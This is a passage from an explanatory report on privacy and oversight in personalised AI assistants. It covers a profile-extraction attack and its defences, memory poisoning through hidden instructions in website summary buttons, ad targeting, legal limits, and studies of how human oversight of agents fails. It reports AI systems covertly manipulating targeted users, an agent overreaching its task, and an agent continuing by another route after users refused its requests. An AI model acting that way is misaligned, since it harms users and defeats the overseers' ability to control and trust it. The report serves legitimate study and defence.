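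Li and colleagues then tested three defences. PrivacyChecker checks whether the information in a reply suits the situation. The theory-of-mind defence assesses what the other party could do with the reply. Counterfactual control compares the agent's choice with the one it would have made without the profile, and withholds choices that reveal too much. The table shows UMPeek's average F1 and the agent's scores on four tests of personalised tasks, with higher task scores meaning more useful answers.

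| Defence | UMPeek's F1 | PersonaMem-v2 | PersonaLens | ETAPP | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyChecker | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Theory of mind | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Counterfactual control | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

After 16 follow-ups, UMPeek still recovered about 90% as much information against the theory-of-mind defence as with no defence, and about 65% as much against PrivacyChecker. Both defences check one reply at a time, so they can allow replies that are harmless individually but revealing together.

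Counterfactual control protected the profile best on average, but the agent did worse on all four tests than with the theory-of-mind defence. When the researchers loosened the control, the task scores rose, but UMPeek also recovered more on three of the four tests. No setting they tried stopped the attack completely while keeping the agent as useful as it was without a defence. The odds calculation predicts this, because the choices that reveal a user's diet are often the ones that get them a suitable dinner.

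### Planting entries in memory

Outsiders can also put information into a profile. In memory poisoning, someone plants a false or self-serving entry in an assistant's memory to influence later answers. This is possible because a language model processes the user's instructions and outside material in the same context window. If the model treats text from a web page as a request by the user, it may save that text as a memory.

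Microsoft (2026) documented companies trying to plant entries in assistants' memories to promote themselves. Their websites offered a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the visitor's assistant with a request for a summary already filled in. The request also contained hidden instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different versions of these requests from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures are counts of attempts, and don't show how many assistants saved the entry or how many people followed a biased recommendation.

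A planted entry can do harm long after the website visit. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* notes that it can affect unrelated conversations, including ones about health and finance. An entry that favours one lender might affect the assistant's advice when Ana asks about her debt, and she would have no reason to connect that advice with a button she clicked months earlier. If she moved her profile to another provider, the entry could go with it.

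Pasted text can cause an assistant to store personal details that nobody intended it to keep. Jarin and colleagues asked five assistants for help with pasted documents, such as emails and notes, that contained personal details along with phrases such as "remember". Copilot stored 65.1% of the details from these documents, compared with 39.8% from ordinary conversations about the same details. Claude stored 47.0%, compared with 31.3%. Claude stored no identifiers, such as phone numbers, from the ordinary conversations, but stored half of those in the pasted text.

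The pasted documents also put many details into one message, so the word "remember" may not explain the whole increase. The details belonged to the account's invented owner, so the test measured accidental storage, not an attack. But it shows that assistants can mistake words in a document for an instruction from the user, which memory poisoning also exploits.

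## What companies may do with user profiles and what the law limits

Personal information can be reused or shared even when an assistant makes no mistake, because the company that runs the assistant already holds the user's conversations and the assistant's saved memories. The company can use them to choose advertisements or train new models, hand them over to comply with a court order, or sell them with the rest of the business.

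### Advertising from one chat or from a lasting profile

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By August the test had expanded to countries including the United Kingdom, Brazil and Japan, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan see the ads below ChatGPT's replies.

A company can choose ads based on the user's current conversation or on information it has kept about them. Someone who asks for a lunch recipe may see an ad for grocery delivery. If the ad system also uses past chats, the same request could bring up an ad for a career coach because the user once asked for help with a cover letter. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a setting that separates the two kinds of ads.

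| Information used to choose an ad | Personalised ads off | Personalised ads on |
|---|---|---|
| The current chat | Yes | Yes |
| General location and language | Yes | Yes |
| Ads the user has hidden or engaged with | No | Yes |
| Past chats and memories | No | Yes, unless the user switches this off separately |

In the original American test of ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI listed past chats among the ordinary inputs for choosing which ads to show. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a later version that asks users to opt in before ads draw on their wider activity. Personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, so Ana, whose debt is in euros, probably wouldn't get them.

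OpenAI doesn't place ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics. Debt is not among the topics it names, and it accepts ads from some financial companies, so a loan ad beside a conversation about a budget seems possible. Because the rule concerns where an ad appears, it also doesn't clearly prevent an illness stored in the assistant's memory from influencing an ad beside a chat about something else.

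Advertisers receive totals of views and clicks, never chats or memories. But a click takes a person to the advertiser's website, and the narrower the ad's audience, the more the click reveals about that person. OpenAI promises guardrails against narrow targeting.

The company also estimates users' ages to keep ads away from minors. It uses signals such as when people use ChatGPT and the general topics they discuss, so it has to profile adults as well as children.

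In October 2025 Meta announced that from December it would use people's conversations with its assistant to choose the posts and ads they saw on Facebook and Instagram. It excluded conversations about topics such as health, religion and politics, and at first left out the EU and the United Kingdom. Google said on its 2025 privacy page for Gemini that users' chats did not influence the ads they saw, and promised to tell them if that changed. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads.

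### Training, human review and legal demands

A company can also train a model on stored conversations. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), a guide from the law firm ZwillGen, explains why training differs from saving memories. Saved memories are typically kept in storage that the company can search by user, so it can find Ana's entries and delete them. If it trains a model on her chats, what the model learns is spread across billions of weights, and nobody can find it by searching for her name.

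OpenAI's terms in 2025 let it train on consumer chats unless the user opted out. Google's terms for Gemini were much the same. In August 2025 Anthropic asked Claude's users whether it could train on their chats, and said it would keep chats for up to five years if users agreed and for 30 days if they refused. Meta told Europeans in April 2025 that it would train on their questions to its assistant, and offered them a form to object.

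Human reviewers sometimes read users' conversations with AI assistants. Google warned in a 2025 notice that reviewers see some Gemini chats, and that it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes their activity. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* reports that Amazon once employed workers to listen to conversations with its Alexa assistant. Reviewers can catch dangerous replies that automated filters miss, but few people think about reviewers when they ask an assistant about a blood test.

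Courts can override a company's promise to delete user data. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including those users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted conversations ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the other side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The experiments on unmasking forum users showed that text can still contain clues to who wrote it after names are removed.

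*When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, points out that courts and authorities have long demanded emails and text messages, and may be able to demand chats with assistants too. The essay suggests giving these chats the kind of special legal protection that medical records and lawyers' correspondence have. It also recommends that companies publish how often their staff open conversations and how many outside requests they receive and fulfil, figures that users can't get from their own accounts.

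### Character.AI's users change hands

Character.AI runs a companion app on which people talk to invented characters. Its parent company filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell or license nearly everything it owned (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026).

According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the plan included chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, of which more than 2.1 million belonged to registered minors. The company had linked each chat to a profile, an IP address and, for users it had flagged, a risk score. Some people had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists or doctors.

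Many Character.AI users had reason to expect confidentiality. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, reports that a "therapist" character told testers from two consumer groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reports that the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the company's written policy "ambiguous". The policy included the line "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but the office thought it allowed the sale of at least some chats.

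The wording mattered because US bankruptcy law restricts sales of personal data that would break a company's own privacy policy. A court can still approve such a sale, but only if an independent ombudsman has had the chance to advise it and nobody has shown that the sale would violate other laws. The court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman, and the US Trustee chose Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert, according to *Keeping Kids Safe*, a press release from Oregon's justice department (Nguyen, 2026).

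On 16 November a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, signed a contract to buy the platform for $10 million. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that the contract required a court order transferring the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI's promises to the buyer about user consent and age checks lapsed at closing, and the buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after that.

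A week later, 42 attorneys general objected. They argued that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could pass the data on without telling anyone. They also complained that the contract named no parent company or investors. They asked the court to reject the terms and insisted that any sale leave out children's chats and other sensitive data.

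The same buyer won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, the company announced on 2 December (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Disney separately won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. Octave Fund I, a venture fund, owns the buyer, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026). Both deals still needed court approval, and a hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

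The announced terms exclude the accounts of users under 18 and the associated data. Adults' data moves with the platform, and the company mentions no exception for their most sensitive chats. The company disputes that this is a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep the service running and users will keep their characters and histories, which benefits those who value them. Its press release also describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards, but that is weaker than a condition in the court's order.

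The sale includes the AI models, so excluding the minors' accounts also leaves open what happens to anything the models learned from them. Kentucky, which sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleges that the company retroactively used people's data to fine-tune its language model and concealed how it used children's data, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale of the data and models until it knows how the company built them.

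Under contextual integrity, an app's new owner is a new recipient of users' information, even if it runs the app exactly as before. Users might accept that, but many disclosed their secrets under terms that included a promise of confidentiality.

The bankruptcy made this transfer unusually visible because the company had to file the contract in court, the states had standing to object, and journalists could compare drafts. If a solvent company changed owners privately, or started using old chats for a new purpose, outsiders might have only a revised privacy policy to examine.

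### The GDPR, one use at a time

The EU's GDPR covers companies that offer services to people in the EU. It allows them to process personal data only if they have a legal basis, such as consent or the need to perform a contract. Each use of a profile must meet the GDPR's requirements separately.

The law gives stronger protection to data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, which a company generally may not process without explicit consent or another specific exception. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection covers data that reveal such facts indirectly, so a memory about buying blood sugar test strips could count even if it never mentions diabetes. Ana could notice a breach by requesting a copy of her data and finding the entry, the method used in the audit of ChatGPT's memories. She or a regulator would then need the company's consent records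 to show that it lacked her consent. If the inference that she has diabetes existed only in the model's activations, it would not appear in her copy.

Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company must specify why it collects data and can't later use the data for an incompatible purpose. If Ana described her debt to get help with a budget, using that information to choose loan ads is a different purpose and needs its own justification. In October 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against Meta, holding that a social network can't use all the personal data it has gathered for advertising without limits on time or type of data. This reasoning would also apply to an assistant that kept years of conversations to target ads. People can also refuse profiling for direct marketing without giving a reason.

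A loan ad that fits Ana's situation surprisingly well might make her suspicious, but it wouldn't prove that the advertising system used her old chats, because she might have mentioned money in the current one. To find out, a regulator or an insider would need records of which data the system used. Secret training on her conversations would be even harder to notice, because a later model is unlikely to repeat anything she would recognise.

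The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have it corrected. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery with good sponge cake for a friend. The system then concludes that the user can eat gluten. The user is best placed to notice this error, because nobody else knows who the cake was for. But they have to find the stored conclusion before it causes harm.

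Users can exercise their right to erasure more easily than they can verify that a company has complied. They can delete a memory and check later whether the assistant still mentions the fact. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) recounts that in July 2025 Miranda Bogen found that some systems deleted memories on request but at other times brought them back. If a fact resurfaces, that suggests a copy survived, perhaps in an old chat. If it doesn't, the company may have deleted it, or the assistant may not have retrieved it. Only an inspection of the company's storage and backups can show which.

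The rules on automated decisions are narrow. People have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, but only if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. It could cover a lender's automatic refusal based on an assistant's profile. It usually wouldn't cover the assistant's advice, because the user makes the decision, however much the advice influenced it. If the assistant never mentions a cheaper lender, the user has no decision to challenge, whereas someone refused a loan at least knows about the refusal and can ask for an explanation.

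### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU AI Act addresses influence more directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, or has that objective. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it also requires material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm.

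Under the Act's preamble, significant harms can include effects on health and finances, and harm can build up over time. The provider doesn't need to have intended the harm, which matters because training on user approval can produce manipulation that nobody designed. The European Commission acknowledges in its 2025 guidelines that AI systems can learn manipulative techniques this way.

The harm requirement still excludes much of what earlier experiments counted as manipulation. A companion app that makes someone feel guilty for leaving may keep them typing for a few more minutes, which is unlikely to be significant harm by itself. An airline customer persuaded to take a voucher instead of a $420 refund loses at most $420, which a court might not consider significant either. A campaign that led someone to stop taking a necessary medicine would be a much clearer case of significant harm.

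The list of vulnerabilities is also limited. The preamble gives extreme poverty as an example of an economic situation, so ordinary credit card debt like Ana's may not qualify. Loneliness isn't named, though a regulator could argue that severe isolation is a social situation. The first ban could still protect people outside these groups if the technique were manipulative enough.

Suppose Ana's assistant steered her towards an expensive loan by playing on her fear of debt collectors. She might regret the loan, but she couldn't easily show that she would have chosen differently without the manipulation. The company could compare similar customers who saw different messages, and it might be able to tell from its records whether the system pressured only anxious users. National authorities enforce the ban, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the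 authorities first need a reason to investigate, and overall satisfaction figures wouldn't give them one if the system targeted only a small minority.

### US consumer protection law

The United States has no general federal law equivalent to the GDPR. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and states have similar laws. Deception covers misleading claims that would matter to a reasonable consumer. OpenAI's voluntary promise not to share chats with advertisers therefore has legal force. If the company broke it, the FTC could compare the promise with internal records. Anyone can collect evidence of some deceptive claims, as the testers did when they recorded Character.AI's "therapist" promising secrecy.

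The FTC can find a practice unfair even if the company made no false statement. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Users can hardly avoid manipulation they can't detect. But the FTC would still have to prove the injury, which would be difficult to do from individual complaints if an assistant gave each of a million people a slightly worse recommendation.

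Under federal law, a company must also get verifiable consent from a parent before it passes on the personal details of a child younger than 13. Parents may notice that a child has an account, but they can't see where the data goes. In California, according to Loomba and Leong, a company must treat the inferences it uses to profile someone as personal information, so users have the same right to correct a wrong guess about them as a wrong fact.

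Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI was the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). It combines claims about data protection with claims about manipulation. The complaint alleges that Character.AI induces people to reveal their most private thoughts and manipulates them with dangerous interactions, as quoted in The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*. Kentucky is seeking penalties and a court order against the practices. These are allegations, but a lawsuit lets the state demand internal documents that users and researchers can't get.

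Attorneys general are also interested in milder forms of influence. In 2025 a coalition of them wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, to warn about sycophantic replies. The letter, which the Iowa Attorney General published, is not a legal ruling, and no US law bans sycophancy as such.

### State laws on companion chatbots

Newer state laws in California and New York define AI companions as systems that simulate a continuing human-like relationship by asking for and remembering past details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. Companies must tell users they are talking to a machine and must have protocols to prevent harm. California also adds protections for minors and requires audits.

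Anyone can open an account to check whether the app discloses that it is a machine and how it responds when a user describes a crisis. But the duties to disclose and to respond to crises do little to limit how a company uses the details its app remembers. An app could remind an adult that it is software and still use what it has stored about their loneliness to keep them chatting. In California, people injured by a violation can sue, but they have to connect the injury to something the law requires.

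Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots goes further on profiling by barring companies from selling or sharing what users type, with limited exceptions, and from using it to select ads for other companies' products. The ad restriction is close to a ban on profile-based advertising, and it also covers ads based on the current chat. But the law protects only users of chatbots that offer something like therapy, so it may not cover someone who discusses the same worries with a general assistant. Researchers could test whether a company follows the ad restriction by describing different problems from otherwise identical accounts and checking whether the ads change. Detecting a secret sale of conversations would require access to the company's records.

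### Chosen and controllable, or neither

OpenAI defends personalised ads by pointing to the choices users have. They can ask why they are seeing an ad, turn personalisation off, or delete the data used for advertising, though OpenAI may take up to 30 days to remove it from its servers. On the free plan, they can also remove ads in exchange for fewer messages and features. Ads also help pay for free access, and a relevant ad can be useful to someone already looking for a product. In March 2026 the company reported that few people dismissed the ads and that its measures of trust had not fallen, but it published no figures.

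Columbia Journalism Review objects that OpenAI's documentation on memory uses the phrase "You're in control" five times, even though ChatGPT created nearly all the saved memories in the audit without an explicit request. But users may welcome a memory they didn't request, and they can delete the others, which weakens the objection.

The objection about incentives is stronger. OpenAI's advertising pilot passed $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks, according to the same article, so the company now has a financial reason to keep people sharing information that makes ads relevant. Privacy International imagines a user whose assistant suggests boxing equipment within her budget. She can't tell whether these are the best products or paid promotions, and she doesn't remember giving the assistant access to her budget. OpenAI's ad labels and its separation of ads from answers should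 let users tell the difference, if they work as described.

Privacy International wants users to be able to verify that a company respects their settings, and wants outsiders to be able to audit how an assistant makes money. Researchers could partly test an ad personalisation setting without the company's help. They could open accounts with different histories, turn personalisation off, and hold the same new conversation in each. If the ads still differed systematically with the histories, the setting would not be working. No comparable test can show whether an employee has read a particular conversation.

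## Why people cannot check every action of a personalised assistant

A rule against manipulation or misuse of data helps users only if somebody notices when an assistant or its provider breaks it. Neither users nor the provider's staff can check everything the assistant writes and does, though that would be the most direct way to notice. There is too much to read, users have nothing to compare their answers with, and some harm builds up slowly from replies that look fine. Closer reading by staff also takes away some of the privacy it is meant to protect.

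### Too much to read

If a reviewer needs five minutes per conversation, reading one million conversations takes about 83,000 hours, a year's work for roughly 46 people. If the 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems each had one conversation a week, the companies would need nearly 1.5 million full-time reviewers to read them all.

Agents make the problem worse because one request can set off dozens of actions. A companion report to the Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety research, concludes that people can't approve each action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation and warns that it can begin long before any failure reveals it. Testing an agent before release doesn't remove the need for later checks, because nobody can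 list in advance every sequence of actions that a flexible agent might take (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026).

Because there are so many conversations, staff may never read the few in which an assistant manipulates someone. With privacy, the main difficulty is that reviewers may discover a disclosure too late to prevent it. For example, an assistant may tell a landlord about a tenant's suspended nursing licence a week before a reviewer reads the conversation.

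### What a random sample can find

A company can read a random sample instead. If r is the share of chats that contain a case reviewers would recognise, and they read n chats, the probability of finding at least one case is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

This formula also gave the risk of a leak over many messages, but here it works in the reviewers' favour.

Suppose an assistant manipulates 2% of users, the share Williams and colleagues used in their training experiment, in 10% of their chats. If those users chat as often as everyone else, r is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or one chat in 500. For a 95% chance of including a case, reviewers need

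n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.002) ≈ 1,500 chats,

or about 125 hours of reading. This assumes that they recognise every case they read. If they recognise only 30%, r falls to 0.0006 and they need about 5,000 chats, or 417 hours.

One person could do that in about ten weeks, so volume alone doesn't prevent a company from finding manipulation this common. Rarer targeting is much harder to find. If the assistant manipulated one user in 10,000, again in 10% of that user's chats, even reviewers who never missed a case would need to read about 300,000 chats.

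Finding one case doesn't prove targeting, because an assistant that treats everyone alike will still sometimes flatter somebody. Suppose this happens by accident in 0.5% of chats. A sample of 1,500 would then contain seven or eight accidental cases and about three targeted ones, and they might look identical. Reviewers could detect the targeting only by comparing the targeted users' chats with everyone else's. About 30 of the chats would come from targeted users, and roughly one in ten of those would contain flattery, compared with one in 200 of the rest. But reviewers would have to know which users to group together, and in Williams and colleagues' experiment the model could pick out its targets by something as arbitrary as a favourite colour.

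Sampling also helps few of the people affected. At this rate, 2,000 of a million chats would be targeted, and the sample of 1,500 would contain about three of them.

### Users see only their own answers

Researchers detected sycophancy and hidden goals by comparing answers, but a user normally sees only one answer. The airline customer urged to take a voucher couldn't know that the same model recommended the refund without the hidden instruction.

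It is hard to tell manipulation from good service when users cannot see what the assistant would have told someone else. If Ana's assistant suggests a lender and explains how the loan fits her budget, the personal detail makes the advice look careful, whether or not the assistant would have suggested a cheaper lender to another user. Without that comparison, she also cannot see some uses of her private information, because her debt can influence an answer that never mentions it.

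Ana could ask the same question with memory turned off, or get a friend to ask it, and compare the answers. That might reveal a large difference, but replies also vary by chance, and some differences are what she wants from a personalised assistant. If the company had biased everyone's answers towards the same lender, her comparison would not reveal the bias.

Users' ratings don't make up for this lack of checking either. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of real conversations with Claude in which people whose beliefs, values or actions drifted away from reality rated those conversations favourably.

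### Replies that look harmless one at a time

Suppose Ana asks her assistant about her debt once a month. An even-handed assistant would mention a certain lender in half of its answers, but hers is biased and mentions it in 60%. Over a year, her assistant would mention the lender about seven times on average, instead of six. An even-handed assistant would still have a 39% chance of mentioning it at least seven times, so twelve answers are far too few for Ana to notice the bias. The company could easily measure the bias across a million similar conversations, but only if it checked for it.

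A reviewer who reads one of those answers also sees little evidence of a problem, because each is a reasonable reply. Some users of the covert assistant in the eight-week persuasion experiment did sense that something was wrong.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information someone needs to judge an agent's action may lie outside the action itself. Sending a travel company a list of dates is harmless unless the agent took the dates from the user's medical appointments. Stored facts can also be hard to judge individually, because some become sensitive only when someone combines them.

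People can be late to discover that an AI agent has harmed their computer files, even where they can inspect the damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which coding agents had misused files or had a flaw that could let them. In the reports that showed whether and when the user noticed, 83% noticed immediately, 10% later and 8% remained unaware. The unaware users were typically victims of silent thefts of passwords or keys, which security researchers had reported. People seldom report harm that they never discover, so the true share of unaware users is probably higher. A missing file is also easier to notice than a gradual change in someone's opinion of a lender.

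### Reading more chats exposes more people

In the sampling example, reviewers read 5,000 chats. About ten contain manipulation, and the reviewers recognise 30% of cases, so they find about three. They also read about 4,990 chats without manipulation, some of them about illnesses or marriages. If they read each user's previous 20 chats as well, to look for slow changes, the total rises to 105,000.

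Companies limit how much user data their own researchers can read. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its agents, used Claude to classify the data because privacy constraints prevented the researchers from inspecting it manually. Outside its own products, Anthropic could see individual actions but could not reconstruct the longer sequences they belonged to. These limits protect customers, but they hide patterns that emerge only over time.

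Reading chats only with users' consent is less intrusive, but users who discuss an illness or an affair may be less likely to consent and easier to manipulate. Automated monitors can reduce how many chats people read, though someone still has to check the monitors.

### A day with an agent that does too much

Users can also check an agent's actions themselves. Before the agent acts, it shows a prompt where the user can allow or refuse the action. This avoids exposing the user's data to the company's staff, and the user usually knows best what they asked for.

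Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well this works for people who don't work in software. In August 2026, 113 US residents supervised an agent through a simulated day that included emails, a trip to the airport and some tidying up in the evening. The agent proposed 18 actions. The user's stated goals required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for. Each person used one of three permission designs:

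- In the first, 34 people approved or refused every action.
- In the second, a model screened the actions for 44 people. It allowed eight automatically and referred ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions.
- In the third, 35 people wrote their own rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

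The third design let the most overreach through, even though people could set firm limits calmly and in advance. User-written rules blocked 39.6% of the overreach, compared with 59.6% when people approved every action and 53.9% when they had the screening model. After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approving every action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the screening design, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

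Most of the rules left the decision until the assistant tried to act. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The 35 people with rules each faced seven overreach actions, 245 in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. People were prompted about the remaining 199 and approved 133, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

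The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when a prompt appeared.

| Overreach action | Approving every action | Screening by a model | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
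| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column is not quite comparable with the others, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see the prompt, and those who remained were probably more permissive to begin with. But this difference can't explain the overall result, since the 39.6% counts every overreach action, including those that a rule blocked.

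Yan could not determine why people with rules approved more. They may have assumed that any action that still reached them had already passed some check. Tiredness is less likely, because they saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for people asked to approve every action. Writing the rules also took time, so they did not reliably spend less time supervising overall.

People reported feeling highly in control in all three designs, with no reliable difference between them. Each person used only one design, so those with the weakest protection had nothing to compare it with.

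Some of the approvals may have been sensible, because Yan counted any action the task didn't call for as overreach, and a traveller might be glad of a call to the airport or a lounge pass. Reading private messages is harder to defend, and it gives a personalised assistant more information for its user model. The money and messages weren't real, so people may have been more relaxed than they would be with their own. They also spent only about 11 minutes on the whole study.

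The random assignment was also imperfect, because Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after the first 100 submissions. This later recruitment doesn't explain the gap between rules and approving every action, which was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, among the 94 people from the original random assignment whose data met the criteria.

The prompts in this study described each action in plain language and didn't recommend approving it. A real assistant might write its own prompts, and if it were trained on user approval, it could learn to make them persuasive.

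### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Programmers who use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can face hundreds of approval prompts in a session.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission to run a command. That figure alone doesn't show fatigue, because most of the commands are probably safe and an attentive person would approve them too. A controlled experiment provides better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about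 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers' attention seems to have fallen as the prompts went on, but more than four-fifths of them missed the command even near the start, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. They also had less to lose because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review prompts badly.

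Asking people to approve more actions can make them less safe. Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who reads each of five requests carefully with one who has already clicked "Approve" 300 times when the malicious request arrives. As a rough estimate from Anthropic's figures, a user who is asked about every action might catch only 5% of dangerous commands, while a user who is asked about a few selected actions might catch 17% of the dangerous commands among them. Asking less often then protects the user better if the selection includes more than about 29% (5/17) of all dangerous commands.

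Prompts can also fail because they leave out information people need. Zhong and colleagues judged that failures of user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The software around the model and the model itself contributed more often than user review, to 218 and 168 reports respectively. Of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the damage was recoverable, 40% involved permanent loss.

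### How programmers supervise their agents

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

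About 77% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to change or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. About 69% interrupted or redirected an agent while it worked, 52% checked the result at the end and 51% set limits beforehand. But 40% sometimes let an agent run with little monitoring, and 42% sometimes skipped the agent's written reasoning because they were tired, short of time or overwhelmed by the amount of text.

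People may be less cautious in practice than these self-reports suggest. In the survey, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. In Yan's study, only 10 of 35 people chose "never" for private information, and many of those who saw a prompt let the agent read private messages. The two groups differ in occupation, and the survey question was hypothetical, while Yan's participants were asked during a task. Even so, people who say in a survey that they would refuse access may still grant it when prompted while planning a trip.

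People who refuse an agent's request can't always tell whether it has complied. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task in a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well.

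New Claude Code users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rises to more than 40%. Interruptions also become more common with experience, from about 5% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages) among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

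The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, by contrast, concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubles but more than nine turns in ten still go uninterrupted. The figures also compare people with different amounts of experience. Those who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, while more cautious people may have stopped using it.

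### Does oversight change form or erode?

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite Anthropic's data as a sign that oversight "shifts in form, rather than disappears". There is a good case for this view, since approving hundreds of safe commands one by one is a poor use of attention, and people seem to engage more when a decision deserves thought. Claude Code's users reject 3% of individual requests but 39% of its plans. The practitioners also said they watched more closely when the work was important or risky.

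Mitchell and colleagues take the opposite view, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation. As a machine takes over more of a task, its operators get less practice and lose track of what is happening, so they are least prepared when a rare failure requires them to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising an agent has the same effect, because people approve decisions they no longer make themselves.

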